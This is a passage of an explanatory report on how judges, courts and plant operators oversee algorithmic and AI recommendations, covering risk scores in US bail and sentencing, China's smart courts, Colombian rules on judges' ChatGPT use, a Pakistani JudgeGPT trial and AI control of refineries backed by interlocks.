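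On average, the judges' choices raised the misconduct rate by 2.4 percentage points, or 15%. About 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm, and nearly 70% made overrides that were no better than random. The roughly 10% who did better than the algorithm were no more experienced than the rest, but they were much less likely to have worked in law enforcement. In a survey, they said they gave more weight to mental health, drug use and a defendant's finances, while the weaker judges gave more weight to demographic factors such as race. The weaker judges also overreacted to recent events. After hearing about a defendant who had been arrested for serious violence while on release, they detained more low-risk people in unrelated cases.

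These findings suggest that a professional's freedom to disagree is not enough to make automated advice safe. Most of these overrides would fail even as a random check. But they also came after little challenge from the defence. Judges generally decided from the written report before the hearing, which usually lasted less than five minutes, and public defenders contributed little. Giving the defence time to present new information might lead to better overrides, though nobody has tested that here.

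The Dane County results seem to contradict this study, since the commissioner there made better decisions than the PSA would have made alone, but the two comparisons differ. Ben-Michael and colleagues judged the PSA by its recommendations, including its tendency to recommend too much bail. Angelova and colleagues ignored how strict the algorithm was and tested only how well it ranked defendants. The city they studied had also developed its tool on local defendants and updated it several times, whereas Dane County's tool did not classify local risk well. Whether a judge should defer to a score therefore depends on local validation, which Wisconsin had also neglected for COMPAS.

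Public pressure did not make judges use the advice better. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, found that judges facing re-election were much more likely to follow recommendations to detain just before the vote. Soon afterwards they went back to deciding as they had before, and misconduct by defendants hardly changed.

### Whether misconduct is the right measure

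Judges can reply that keeping misconduct low is not their only duty, and this is a strong reply when it comes to sentencing. The Wisconsin court listed deterrence, rehabilitation, retribution and keeping offenders away from the public among the purposes of a sentence, and a risk score does not measure what someone deserves. A Virginia judge who is lenient with a 19-year-old may predict less accurately than the checklist but still give the better sentence.

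The reply is weaker for bail. In the city that Angelova and colleagues studied, the law required judges to consider only the risk of misconduct. The researchers found similar results when they counted only missed court dates or only violent crime, and when they weighted each kind of misconduct by its cost to society. Their measure still has limits, because an arrest does not prove a crime, and comparing decisions at each judge's existing release rate cannot show whether she jails too many people.

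An appeal to values can also hide prejudice, as Virginia's more lenient treatment of high-scoring white defendants suggests. Written reasons would help reviewers distinguish values from prejudice. Virginia judges must justify a sentence outside the state's guidelines, but for a low-risk offender the guidelines allow both diversion and the usual term, so a judge can ignore the recommendation without explaining why.

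The second objection is that researchers see outcomes only for people whom judges release. A defendant in jail cannot miss court, so nobody knows whether the algorithm would have been right to release him. The share of judges who do worse than the algorithm could be anywhere from 0% to 98%, depending on whether all, some or none of the detained defendants would have behaved well.

Angelova and colleagues narrow that range by using the near-random assignment of cases to judges. Some judges release almost everyone below a given score, and their results show roughly how that whole group behaves. The researchers then extend the trend across judges to estimate what would happen if a judge released the whole group. Several versions of the calculation gave similar answers. The 90% figure is an estimate that depends on this extrapolation, so it deserves less confidence than a direct count.

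### Auditing a score and auditing a judge

Even a secret score has an advantage over a judge's private impression because it leaves a number behind. An auditor can compare thousands of recorded scores with later arrests. If she has access to the software, she can also change one fact about a defendant and run it again, like the researchers who sent out résumés that differed only in the name. She can't run the same test on a judge, who would remember the first sentencing. Supporters of scores conclude that discrimination is easier to find in an algorithm than in a human mind.

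*Machine Bias*, ProPublica's investigation of the COMPAS risk score, is the best-known example. Angwin, Larson and colleagues (2016) obtained scores from Broward County, Florida, through a public records request and checked who was charged with new crimes. Among people who did not reoffend, COMPAS had labelled black defendants high-risk far more often than white ones. Northpointe, the developer of COMPAS, disputed the analysis, partly over what fairness means.

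Suppose a tool labels people in two groups of 100, and in both groups 60% of those labelled high-risk and 20% of those labelled low-risk are rearrested. If 50 people in the first group and 30 in the second are rearrested, the tool must have labelled 75 people high-risk in the first group and 25 in the second. Among people who were not rearrested, 30 of 50 in the first group had the high-risk label, compared with 10 of 70 in the second. The label predicts rearrest equally well in both groups, but people who are not rearrested are about four times as likely to receive it if they belong to the first group. An audit can reveal this conflict, but a legislature or court has to decide whether it matters more that the label means the same thing in both groups or that both groups have the same error rate.

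Researchers can audit judges too, but Angelova and colleagues needed tens of thousands of cases to do it, and their estimates for individual judges were still generally too imprecise to show reliably which ones performed well. A score is easier to test because the same rule applies to every defendant. Recorded scores can also help researchers detect bias in the people who use them. Stevenson and Doleac needed them to find that some Virginia judges treated black and white defendants with the same score differently.

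Auditing risk scores depends on legal access to data. Virginia's sentencing commission keeps a database of felony sentences and released it in response to a public records request. The database did not include race, so Stevenson and Doleac matched it to court records that another researcher had collected from a public website. They could not do this for two counties, Alexandria and Fairfax. If a state kept its scores confidential or never recorded them, outsiders could not examine them any more easily than a judge's mind. An audit of thousands of cases also does little for someone in Loomis's position. It might show that COMPAS overestimates the risk of people like him on average, but he still could not show how it produced his own score.

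### Use and law in 2026

Risk scores are now common in American criminal justice. Stevenson and Doleac counted 28 states that used them at sentencing in 2019, and at least seven more where some counties did. McKay (2025) reports in *Who decides?* that many states also use them before trial. The rules vary, and some cover only certain offenders. For example, Colorado's entry in the list in Stevenson and Doleac's *Online Appendix* (2023) is specific to sex offenders.

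*Loomis* remains the leading case on secret scores at sentencing, but it binds only Wisconsin's courts. According to SCOTUSblog's *Loomis v. Wisconsin*, Loomis asked the United States Supreme Court to decide whether a company's trade secrets can prevent a defendant from challenging a score's scientific validity. The Court declined to hear the case in 2017, so there is no national ruling on this. Stevenson and Doleac observe that courts have done little to restrict proprietary tools.

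The research gives no strong reason to require risk scores or to ban them. In *Man and Machine*, Dyevre (2026) reviews the evidence and concludes that such aids have had "at most modest effects" on pretrial and sentencing decisions so far. That evidence mostly concerns simple checklists, not the generative AI that some judges now use to help write their rulings.

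## AI for judges in China and Colombia

In parts of China, software compares a judge's draft ruling with earlier rulings, and a judge whose draft looks unusual may have to justify it to superiors before issuing it. An American judge, by contrast, can depart from a risk score without permission. In Colombia, judges began using ChatGPT on their own initiative, and the Constitutional Court later set limits on its use.

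Judges in both countries use AI to find legal sources and draft text, but the courts are not equally independent. China's Supreme People's Court ranks below the Communist Party, as Chesterman, Bennett Moses and Pagallo note in *All Rise for the Honourable Robot Judge?* Colombia's Constitutional Court insists that no use of AI may restrict judges' independence.

### How China's smart courts work

China's court automation programme, "smart courts", officially aims to get through millions of cases a year and make rulings more consistent. China Justice Observer's *Similar Judgments for Similar Cases* (2019) explains the policy behind the second aim. Judges should apply the same criteria as in earlier cases, including their own court's, and the Supreme People's Court promotes this as a way to supervise trials.

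The software can affect a ruling at three points. The first is before the decision, when the judge must search for similar cases and an algorithm selects them. *Algorithmic Control and Judicial Conformity* (Luo, 2026) reports that court authorities, rather than the law, often define which cases count as similar.

Some courts also have software that writes a draft. A court in Suzhou's Wujiang district tried a "one-click" process that produced both the reasons and the sentence in simple criminal cases. Newer systems, still experimental, fill in templates to draft a whole judgment, from the facts to the verdict. Judges at one court in Jiangsu province told Luo this was "multiple-choice justice", with little room for their own views.

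The software compares the judge's draft with earlier rulings and issues a warning if they differ greatly. Zheng Ge, a law professor cited by Beijing Review, writes that the warning can go to the judge's superiors as well as to the judge. According to Luo, the judge must then justify the departure to the court's leadership before proceeding. In the city of Yibin, each court chooses in advance which kinds of cases the system will flag. A warning goes to a higher-ranked court, where a person examines the case and can use the same system to guide the lower court, according to Jamestown Foundation's *Automation and Digitalization of Justice in China's Smart Court Systems*.

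These arrangements vary because the central authorities set the principles and local courts experiment with ways to carry them out. Chen reported in the *South China Morning Post* that, according to a 2022 statement by the Supreme People's Court's information centre, the smart court system reached the desk of every working judge. That does not mean every judge receives deviation warnings or every warning goes to a superior.

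In December 2022 China's Supreme People's Court told courts that AI may assist judges but may not decide cases, and that judges remain responsible for their rulings. This rule restricts the software but not the superiors who receive its warnings. Judges therefore have a reason to follow the software even when they are sure it is wrong, because doing so can spare them a meeting with the court's president. A judge who changes a draft for this reason has still formally made the decision.

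### Consistency or control

There is a good case for checking whether rulings are consistent. Two people who commit the same offence in the same circumstances should not receive very different sentences because they came before different judges. Comparing rulings could also expose a judge who favours a local company or official. Chinese courts previously relied on superiors to review rulings, which Chesterman and colleagues say was impractical and undermined the authority of the judge who heard the case. If software checks every draft and refers only the unusual ones, superiors could in principle interfere less.

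Whether this reduces favouritism depends on which rulings the software compares drafts with. Suppose judges in a city have long sided with its largest employer in contract disputes. If the software compares drafts with the city's rulings, it will flag a judge who decides against the employer. If it compares them with rulings from the whole country, it may flag the judges who favour the employer.

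In either case the software detects that a ruling is unusual, not that it is wrong. Researchers can test an American risk score against later arrests, but they have no such outcome for checking a deviation warning. If judges change their drafts to avoid warnings, the rulings in the database become more uniform, and the next departure looks even more unusual.

Luo sees the programme mainly as a means of control, and quotes a provincial high court's description of the change as a move from "person-watching-person to algorithm-watching-person". He says judges start from the outcome the software recommends and then look for precedents to support it. Litigants told him that keyword-based filing systems may reject unusual claims. He also argues that appeals mean less when a decision already matches the algorithm's recommendation. The Yibin arrangement suggests a more concrete concern, that litigants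 who appeal a ruling guided by a higher court are asking that court to reconsider its own advice.

Luo's evidence, from fieldwork and documents, shows how the systems can constrain judges, but not how many drafts they change or what happens to appeals. The best-known official figure, a cut of more than a third in judges' workload, comes from the Supreme People's Court's own information centre and does not measure the quality of rulings.

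Outside researchers would find the effects of warnings hard to measure even with every published judgment, because a judgment does not show the draft that came before it. If sentences became more alike after a court introduced warnings, judges might have stopped favouring local interests, or they might have stopped making justified exceptions. To tell which had happened, researchers would need the court's internal records of warnings, the drafts before and after each warning, and an independent assessment of which draft was better.

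### The Colombian judge who consulted ChatGPT

In 2022 a mother in Cartagena asked her autistic son's health insurer to waive his treatment fees and pay for transport to his therapy. When it did not, she brought a *tutela*, a fast procedure for protecting constitutional rights, and won. A second judge upheld the decision in January 2023. His ruling included questions he had put to ChatGPT 3.5 and its answers.

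Colombia's Constitutional Court reviewed the case in *Sentencia T-323 de 2024*. It asked whether a judge or a machine had made the decision, and whether the reasons might contain hallucinations, false statements that a language model presents as fact. It found no breach of due process, because the judge had reached his decision before he consulted ChatGPT. It also found that he had protected the family's privacy by keeping personal details out of his questions, but had not fully met the duties of transparency and responsibility.

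The court inferred from the structure of the written ruling that the judge had decided the case before he consulted ChatGPT. In the text, he stated his position, set out the constitutional rules and a precedent, and resolved the question of fees before he introduced ChatGPT. This is weak evidence, since a judge who had consulted ChatGPT first could have written the same text. The sentencing judge's assurance in *Loomis* had the same weakness.

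T-323 is more useful for the duties it sets for later cases. Judges and their staff must verify the information they take from AI, and a heavy caseload does not excuse copying its text unchecked. If a judge overlooks a hallucination, the ruling's reasons may be false, which can itself violate due process. The court listed 12 principles, including transparency, human control and a ban on replacing human reasoning. It also ordered the Higher Council of the Judiciary, which administers the courts, to issue guidelines within four months.

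### Guidelines and compliance

Colombia's Higher Council of the Judiciary surveyed court staff in July 2024. About 30% of respondents had used AI tools at work, mostly commercial and free versions of generative AI. The council's resulting guidelines, *Agreement PCSJA24-12243* (2024), apply to all judges and court employees and set stricter conditions for tasks closer to the judge's decision.

| Task | Rule |
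|---|---|
| Writing official letters, translating, scheduling | AI allowed |
| Finding and summarising case law, drafting procedural orders | Detailed review of the output |
| Summarising testimony, helping with the reasons for a decision | Special care over transparency, accountability and privacy |
| Assessing evidence, making value judgements, resolving legal problems | No AI |

If generative AI contributes to a substantive decision, the judge must record the tool, the model, the company, the date, the purpose and the prompts (the instructions given to the AI), and must mark the text the AI produced. A litigant can then see what the judge asked and dispute the answer, whereas Loomis had no access to the formula behind his score. The guidelines are less clear about which tasks they permit. They let AI assist with decisions on standard, recurring legal problems but forbid its use to resolve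 legal problems, and a busy judge could easily put the same task in either category.

In November 2025, Colombia's Supreme Court applied the duty to verify sources in *STC17832-2025* (Corte Suprema de Justicia, 2025). A tribunal in Sincelejo had ended a creditor's lawsuit because of two years of inactivity, supporting its decision with two quotations attributed to Supreme Court rulings. Both rulings existed, but neither contained the quoted words. The Supreme Court set the decision aside and gave the tribunal 48 hours to decide again. It did not find that anyone had used AI, but held that judges must check their sources whatever tools they use.

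According to the Supreme Court's summary, the creditor had complained about how the tribunal applied the two-year limit, not about invented quotations. The court discovered the quotations were invented when it looked up the rulings. Anyone with access to the case law could have done the same, so a false citation is much easier to prove than a faulty risk score.

Another case depended on access to the court's file. El Cronista's *Corte Suprema pone freno a una escandalosa sentencia hecha con inteligencia artificial* reports that defence lawyers in Cali found a draft conviction there before the trial had ended. The draft assessed the evidence, imposed 18 years in prison and showed signs of having been written with AI. The Supreme Court upheld the defendant's right to an impartial trial. A draft written by a clerk would have been just as improper, but AI makes such drafts quicker to produce.

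These cases show that Colombian courts will correct one another, but not how often judges comply with the guidelines. Gutiérrez and Peralta's *Usos, percepciones y gobernanza de los sistemas de inteligencia artificial* reports three surveys of court staff about their use and views of AI. A survey cannot establish whether judges who used ChatGPT disclosed it in their rulings. The guidelines require the council to collect information on how staff use AI, but they do not require it to check a sample of rulings, and they set no penalties. No systematic audit of compliance appears to have been published. For now, enforcement depends largely on litigants bringing challenges.

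### A randomised trial in Pakistan

Neither country has good measurements of how AI affects judges' work. *Courts of Tomorrow* (Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash, 2026) describes a large trial of an AI tool for judges in Pakistan. Pakistan has fewer than two judges per 100,000 people, compared with 22 in the European Union, and its courts had 2.26 million pending cases in 2024. The researchers built JudgeGPT, a chatbot based on OpenAI's GPT-4 models. For each question, it searches about 129,000 Pakistani rulings and statutes, gives the model the ten most relevant passages and cites them in footnotes that the judge can open.

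The researchers randomly assigned 1,559 trial judges to three groups. The first group of 1,197 received JudgeGPT and six lectures on how to use it and check its answers. The second group of 180 received JudgeGPT and a general course on technology and law, and the third group of 182 took only the general course. Judges in the first group sent about 212 prompts on average, compared with 25 in the second. The JudgeGPT lectures also led judges to use the tool more for summarising and improving text and less for open-ended legal questions, where false answers are more likely.

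The researchers also estimate that courts resolved 1,848 more cases a year, a rise of 6.3%, in a district where about 20% of judges had received the tool and the training in early 2024. This result is less certain than the figures on use, because the court records cover whole districts rather than individual judges. Judges volunteered for the course, so courts in districts with many trained judges may have been improving for other reasons. The records cover only one year after the training began.

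The estimate also looks too large. If the 20% of judges with the training produced the whole increase, each resolved about 32% more cases, or about 36 more a month given the study's average of 115 per judge. Yet trained judges sent JudgeGPT only about 22 prompts a month over the first 40 weeks. One answer could help with several cases, and the course may have taught judges other ways to save time, but a smaller true effect seems more likely.

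The trial also departed from its original plan. The AEA RCT Registry, where researchers record their plans in advance, lists a design with about 800 judges in two rounds. Mehmood and colleagues say they made the changes mainly because court records and usage data became available later. They also built the tool they were testing, although they could not influence the official court statistics.

Quality showed no sign of falling. Appeals per 1,000 resolved cases declined by less than 1%, and the decline was not statistically significant under the strictest corrections. It will take years to learn whether higher courts reverse more of these rulings. The researchers also used a language model to compare opinions that each judge had written before and after the training. The model rated the later opinion better in about 59% of comparisons for judges with the tool and specific training, and in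 42% for judges without the tool. Two Pakistani lawyers' choices matched the model's about as often as they matched each other's. But judges submitted these opinions through the course, so the opinions may not be typical of the judges' work.

About a fifth of the prompts asked JudgeGPT to do a substantial part of the judging, such as assessing the right outcome or writing an order with little input from the judge. Many of these requests would break the Colombian guidelines. Pakistan's Supreme Court has also told judges to verify the tool's references and leave decisions to humans. The researchers could count such requests because their platform stored every conversation. A litigant who sees only the final ruling could not know that the judge had asked the tool for this kind of help.

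### What judicial independence changes

In Pakistan, researchers used judges' stored conversations with AI to study how they work. A superior who controls promotions could use the same records to see which way a judge is leaning in an undecided case. Under Colombia's guidelines, the prompts go in the case record, where the parties can use them to challenge the ruling. In the Chinese courts that Luo describes, court leaders learn of an unusual draft before there is a ruling to challenge. A record of a judge's AI use therefore makes the judge answerable to whoever can read it and act on it, and only an independent judge can safely ignore what a superior thinks it shows.

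Independent review by Colombia's high courts is more impartial than China's warning system, but it mostly covers rulings that someone contests, which leaves more errors for litigants to find. China's warnings can reach drafts that nobody has complained about, much as physicians in the Texas insurance trial reviewed refusals without waiting for patients to appeal. The Chinese system can therefore examine far more cases, but its reviewers may replace a right decision with a merely conventional one.

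Court software could warn only the judge when a draft ruling departs from rulings in similar cases. The judge would then explain the departure in the published ruling, where the parties and an appeal court could assess it. An independent body could check a random sample of rulings for false citations and undisclosed AI text, without seeing drafts or influencing pending cases. Colombia could add these checks to its guidelines without giving anyone new power over a judge's decision. In China, hiding the warnings from judges' superiors would remove the supervision that the "similar judgments" policy was partly meant to provide.

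## AI recommendations in process plants

An explosion can't be reversed the way a higher court can reverse a judge who followed bad advice, so refineries, chemical works and power stations rely mainly on protection that acts before anyone is hurt. Where the danger is serious, engineers install a separate safety system that can stop the process regardless of the AI's output or the operator's decisions. A plant with such a system can use software that is sometimes wrong, provided somebody makes sure that the safety system works.

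### What the software advises

A refinery heats crude oil in a distillation column, which separates it into products with different boiling points. Operators choose set points, which are target values for temperatures, flows and pressures. For decades, automatic controllers have moved the valves to reach those targets. Newer software recommends the set points, a job that used to depend on staff with years of experience.

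Other software advises on maintenance and gives early warning of faults. The Liaison Council of Three Ministries' *Guidelines on Assessment of AI Reliability in the Field of Plant Safety* (2021), from a joint body of Japanese government departments, explain how to judge such systems. The council's *Summary of Reliability Assessment Practical Examples* (2021) applies the method to seven industrial projects, which include these kinds of advice:

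| Advice | Who normally acts on it | Most harmful error |
|---|---|---|
| A set point | Operator, or the control system directly | A value outside the safe range |
| When to measure a pipe's thickness | Maintenance engineer | Predicting a thicker wall than the real one |
| When to replace a catalyst, which requires a shutdown | Maintenance engineer | Warning too late to plan the shutdown |
| A sign of trouble, minutes to days ahead | Operator | No warning |

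The opposite errors mostly cost money. If the software underestimates the thickness of a pipe wall, the company replaces a sound pipe.

Most AI software that makes recommendations in process plants predicts numbers. Large language models are typically used in a company's business network, away from the equipment, according to *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025). CISA, the American cybersecurity agency, wrote this guidance with eight other agencies, and the nine agencies represent seven countries. Operational technology means the computers that monitor and control physical equipment.

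### Deployments in Japan and Saudi Arabia

In two of the Japanese projects, software chooses set points, but the operator's role differs. At the chemical company JSR, the software proposed energy-saving values for a distillation process and the operator decided whether to use them. The oil company ENEOS designed its system to apply the values directly, so it makes automated decisions rather than recommendations.

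ENEOS has run a crude oil distillation unit at its Kawasaki refinery continuously in this way since January 2024, according to its joint announcement with its software partner, Preferred Networks (ENEOS, 2024). The unit has 24 main factors to control and 930 sensors to watch. ENEOS's *Automatic plant operation by Artificial Intelligence (AI)* reports that the system is more economical, stable and efficient than manual operation.

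Advice can also be a stage on the way to direct control. *"A world's first" is now routine* (Yokogawa, 2023) describes how the control-system supplier Yokogawa introduced its software at an ENEOS Materials chemical plant. Yokogawa first trained the software on a simulator of the plant. Operators then entered its recommended values by hand while engineers refined the model. The software controlled the real process only after this stage. Yokogawa reports that in the field test the software kept liquid levels stable in summer and winter, while outside temperatures varied by about 40°C.

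At the Fadhili gas plant in Saudi Arabia, Aramco and Yokogawa use several AI agents to control the removal of acid gases. Gas Processing News' *Aramco and Yokogawa commission multiple autonomous control AI agents* (2025) reports that the plant initially used 10–15% less steam and amine, the chemical that absorbs the gases. A detailed evaluation was still under way.

These results come from the companies that built or bought the systems, and they measure efficiency, not safety. A plant could save 15% of its steam while becoming slightly more likely to have a serious accident, and a short trial would not reveal the added risk because such accidents are rare. The plant's safety depends on what happens when the software is wrong. At Fadhili, and in both Japanese projects where the software chooses set points, the companies kept the plant's existing safety functions.

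### Layers of protection

An interlock forces equipment into a safe state when a measurement crosses a fixed limit. If a reactor gets too hot, for example, the interlock may cut off the raw materials. The interlock does not use the AI's output, so it can act even when that output is badly wrong. The Japanese guidelines distinguish interlocks from a weaker safeguard, a program that checks the AI's output and overwrites any value outside a permitted range.

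Suppose the software gives dangerous advice once in 1,000 shifts, the operator misses it once in 10 times, and the interlock fails once in 100. If these failures are unrelated, the chance of an accident in any one shift is

1/1,000 × 1/10 × 1/100 = 1/1,000,000

A plant with three shifts a day would have about one accident every 900 years. If nobody enforces testing and the interlock fails one time in 10, the risk rises tenfold.

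| Change to the example | Accidents per million shifts | Average years between accidents |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 913 |
| Operator misses half of the bad advice | 5 | 183 |
| Interlock fails once in 10 | 10 | 91 |
| Both of these | 50 | 18 |

The manager could not tell from experience which row describes her plant. Over ten years, a plant has a 99% chance of no accident with the well-tested interlock and a 90% chance with the neglected one. A clean record is therefore weak evidence of safety, and somebody has to examine the interlock itself.

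Testing matters so much because an interlock can break without anyone noticing until the day it is needed. For a single device, engineers use the approximation

average chance of failure when needed ≈ rate of hidden failures × time between tests ÷ 2

A device that develops a hidden failure once in 50 years on average has a failure rate of 0.02 a year. With yearly tests, it will fail about 1% of the times it is needed. With a test every ten years, it will fail about 10% of those times, which is the tenfold increase in the example.

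### Why the layers can fail together

Multiplying the probabilities is correct only if the layers fail independently. A stuck temperature sensor could give the software, the operator and the interlock the same wrong reading. If 1% of the bad recommendations came from a sensor that all three share, accidents in the first example would be 11 times as frequent, a slightly larger increase than neglecting the tests would cause.

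Safety layers with separate sensors can still fail together if their owner is careless. At the Buncefield fuel depot in England in 2005, a gauge stuck while petrol was flowing into a tank, and the independent switch that should have stopped the flow did not work. The petrol overflowed and exploded, injuring more than 40 people. No AI was involved, and Britain had an experienced safety regulator. A company that cuts its maintenance budget can weaken the gauge, the switch and the operator's training in the same year.

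Good software may make the operator a weaker safeguard. CISA warns that staff who rely on AI can lose the skill to run equipment by hand and may miss a danger that the software has missed. False alarms also distract them. The Japanese companies want automation partly because experienced operators are becoming scarce, so there may be fewer and less practised people to take over from the software when needed.

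AI can also connect systems that engineers had kept apart. If the software has a permanent link from an outside network into the plant, an attacker could use that link to reach the controls. CISA therefore prefers designs in which the plant sends data out and nobody outside has lasting access.

Interlocks don't protect against every bad AI recommendation. They can stop an overheating reactor, but they can't keep a corroded pipe from failing. In a project by Mitsubishi Chemical and NEC, software sorts photographs of pipes by degree of corrosion, and engineers check the images it classes as corroded. Mitsubishi Chemical continued its inspection patrols in parallel. If it dropped them to save money, nobody would look at a pipe that the software had wrongly cleared. Similarly, when a sepsis alert system misses a case, physicians have no alert to review.

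### The rules for each layer

Interlocks have the most developed rules. The international standard IEC 61508 covers electronic safety systems in general, and IEC 61511 applies the same approach to the process industries. Engineers first work out how much a safety function must reduce a risk, then assign it a safety integrity level from 1 to 4. For a system that is rarely called on, level 1 means it fails between 1% and 10% of the times it is needed, and each higher level cuts both figures tenfold. The standards also require regular tests to show that the system still performs as designed.

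The Japanese guidelines do not allow a machine learning component to be rated level 2 or higher, which keeps it out of the most critical safety functions. They do not treat several such components as reliable backups for one another. They also require a separate assessment for each plant, much as a hospital must validate a sepsis model on its own patients. But they cover only errors of judgement by the machine learning component, not faulty hardware, other software or the procedures that staff follow.

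The ministries wrote the guidelines partly because owners did not trust the software enough to use it. One plant owner said that without a proper assessment, it could let AI manage only unimportant equipment, which might not need maintenance anyway. This supports the view that independent standards can help make AI useful, although a few comments cannot show how many projects the lack of standards prevented.

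International standards for AI in safety systems are less settled. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024) is a technical report, which gives information but sets no requirements. CISA observes that existing AI standards mostly suit office computing and that AI may not meet the strict safety standards of industrial plants.

A safety standard protects people only if someone makes companies follow it. The main American law for process plants is the process safety management standard, which applies to sites with large amounts of listed dangerous chemicals. It requires companies to analyse hazards, test equipment such as emergency shutdown systems, and review changes to a process before making them. The European Union's Seveso III Directive requires the most dangerous sites to submit safety reports and requires public authorities to inspect those sites. Neither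 law was written with AI in mind, so a company could argue that software moving set points within an approved range does not change the process and needs no review.

The EU's Machinery Regulation, due to apply from January 2027, will bar manufacturers from selling certain safety components whose behaviour can change through machine learning until an outside body has assessed them. The rule does not cover software that only recommends a set point. It also applies to products when they are sold, so it cannot ensure that a plant tests a component ten years later.

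The CISA guidance, which is voluntary, comes closest to covering the recommendation itself. It advises companies to limit AI's direct control of equipment unless a human is involved, to log inputs and outputs, and to set thresholds for returning to ordinary automation. It states that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in plants. It also suggests asking vendors to disclose any sign that their AI can give improper advice.

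The strictest rules therefore apply to the interlock and the loosest to the AI. This is reasonable because an inspector can test an interlock far more easily than she can predict every mistake of a learned model or a tired operator. In the worked example, making any layer ten times as reliable has the same effect, so it makes sense to start with the easiest one to check. The approach is less convincing for maintenance advice, where there may be no interlock to catch a wrong prediction. It also requires honest and sufficiently frequent inspections, which researchers have tested in factories in Gujarat and California.

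### Who can challenge the advice

An operator can reject a recommended value before it takes effect. Once the software controls the plant directly, she has to notice a problem and intervene, and CISA warns that problems can grow before operators become aware of them. Noticing and intervening are easier if the software's plan resembles her own way of working. *Optimizing Operation Recipes with Reinforcement Learning for Safe and Interpretable Control* (2025) proposes keeping the familiar recipe for running a process, such as raising a temperature steadily until a condition is met, and using AI to improve its details. An operator could then see which step had changed. The method worked well in a simulated industrial polymer reactor, but a simulation cannot show whether real operators catch more errors with it.

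The operator's strongest power is to stop the process. California's refinery safety regulation requires employers to let the operator in charge shut down a unit because of a safety hazard, and to let any worker refuse a task that could reasonably cause death or serious injury. EU law protects workers who leave their post in the face of serious and imminent danger. These rights help only if workers can use them without damaging their careers. An unnecessary shutdown is expensive and visible, so an operator may hesitate to order one when the software shows nothing wrong, much as fear of liability may make a physician hesitate to dismiss an alert.

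Worker representatives have more influence over whether a company adopts a system than over a particular recommendation. The American standard requires employers to consult employees and their representatives when they analyse hazards, and EU law requires consultation about the safety effects of new technology. Representatives could use these consultations to demand that patrols continue or that operators regularly practise running the plant by hand. They would have to do this before the system goes into use, because there is no time to consult them about a single set point during a night shift.

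People who live near a plant share the danger without having chosen the software or seen its advice. The Seveso directive gives them information about hazardous sites and a chance to comment on new sites and major modifications, but no way to question a set point. The Ministry of Health, Labour and Welfare's *プラント保安分野のAI導入促進の取り組み*, a briefing on promoting AI in Japanese plants, lists the difficulty of explaining AI's safety to local governments and residents among the obstacles to adoption. Residents could more easily judge whether an inspector had tested the interlocks this year and published the results than whether the AI was safe.

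### How much freedom plant managers have

A plant manager can refuse a recommendation only if her head office allows it. Bloom, Sadun and Van Reenen, in *The Organization of Firms Across Countries* (2012), measured how much freedom plant managers have. In 2006 their team interviewed managers at almost 4,000 manufacturing firms in 12 countries, asking how much they could invest without permission and who decided on hiring, new products and sales. The interviewers scored the answers without the managers' knowledge and knew nothing about the firms' finances.

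The study starts with a chief executive who cannot decide everything herself. Suppose plant managers handle 60% of problems and get 90% of those right, while she handles the rest without error. The firm gets 94% right. She could raise this share by making more decisions herself, but she would have time for fewer plants. The more she trusts her managers to do the right thing, the more she gains by delegating.

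The data fit this prediction. In regions where 12 percentage points more people agreed that "most people can be trusted", plant managers' freedom was 0.15 of a standard deviation higher. The difference was about half as large after the researchers controlled for country, industry and other differences. The link was much stronger where the chief executive worked at a different site and could not easily watch the manager. Firms in the United States, Britain, Sweden and Germany delegated more than those in China, India, Japan and Greece.

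Among places with similar trust, income and population, managers had 0.58 of a standard deviation more freedom for each additional point on a World Bank rule-of-law index that runs from −2.5 to 2.5. Bloom and colleagues suggest that employers can delegate more safely where courts enforce contracts. This finding is weaker than the one on trust, because the 12 countries differ in many ways besides their courts. The researchers tested whether trust causes delegation by comparing multinational firms from different home countries, but they had no such test for the rule of law. Only about 15% of the variation in managers' freedom was between countries, so a manager's firm matters far more than her country.

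The survey also had no questions about software or safety. It gives a reason to expect that managers in countries with reliable courts can more easily reject a recommendation from head office, but nobody asked them whether they do.

Predictive software may reduce that freedom. In *Predictive Analytics and Organizational Architecture*, Labro, Lang and Omartian studied more than 25,000 American plants and found that headquarters decided which data to collect, and that this was associated with less delegation to the plant. The software may not be the cause, since firms that were already centralising might have been keener to buy it. But it could plausibly contribute, because if head office can see both the recommendation and what the manager did, she may have to explain every departure from it, like a Chinese judge whose draft triggers a warning.

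### What makes predictions profitable

The best data on whether such software raises productivity come from surveys that American plants must answer by law. For *The Power of Prediction*, Brynjolfsson, Jin and McElheran (2021) worked with the Census Bureau to ask more than 30,000 plants how often they used predictive analytics, meaning statistical models that forecast demand or production, for example. More than 70% of the plants used predictive analytics by 2010. Those plants were 1–3% more productive on average, which meant $464,000 to $918,000 more in sales from the same inputs.

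The productivity gains appeared only after plants adopted analytics, which is evidence against the possibility that more productive plants were simply more likely to adopt it. A second test used government requirements to collect data, which pushed some plants towards analytics regardless of their success. Both tests suggest that analytics raised productivity, although plants under such requirements may differ from others in ways that also affect productivity.

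Almost all the gains went to plants with at least one of three things: a large existing investment in information technology, a well-educated workforce, or a production process designed for efficient, steady flow instead of flexibility. Such a process is more typical of refineries and large chemical works than of workshops that make something different every week. As with the clinics in Nairobi, the benefit seems to have depended heavily on the organisation using the software.

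AI in the narrower sense was still uncommon in American factories a few years later. *The Adoption of Industrial AI in America* (McElheran, Yang and colleagues, 2026) found that 22.8% of about 28,500 plants used any in 2021. *The Rise of Industrial AI in America* (2025), by the same researchers, found that productivity fell after adoption before it rose, as plants accumulated unfinished goods, bought robots and cut jobs. Early adopters that survived the initial losses later grew faster on average. A company in that first period has a strong motive to save money elsewhere, and maintenance is an easy budget to cut.

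All these plants operated under American law, so the surveys cannot show whether the gains depend on strong public institutions. The surveys also measured productivity, not accidents, so a plant that raised its profits by testing its interlocks less often would count as a success.

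## Auditors and inspectors at factories in Gujarat and California

The interlocks that protect a plant from bad AI advice depend on the people who test them, and a company that picks its own tester may prefer one who finds nothing wrong. Economists have measured the effect of this conflict of interest at factories in Gujarat, a state in western India, where auditors measure pollution. Others have studied government safety inspections in California. None of this work involved AI, but in Gujarat factories were selected at random for closer scrutiny, so those trials come closer than the hospital and court cases to showing that an institution causes safer conduct.

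### Auditors who worked for the polluter

In 1996 the Gujarat High Court set up India's first system of independent environmental audits. An audit firm visited each highly polluting plant three times a year, measured what came out of its pipes and chimneys, and reported to the plant and to the Gujarat Pollution Control Board, the state regulator. The plant chose and paid the firm.

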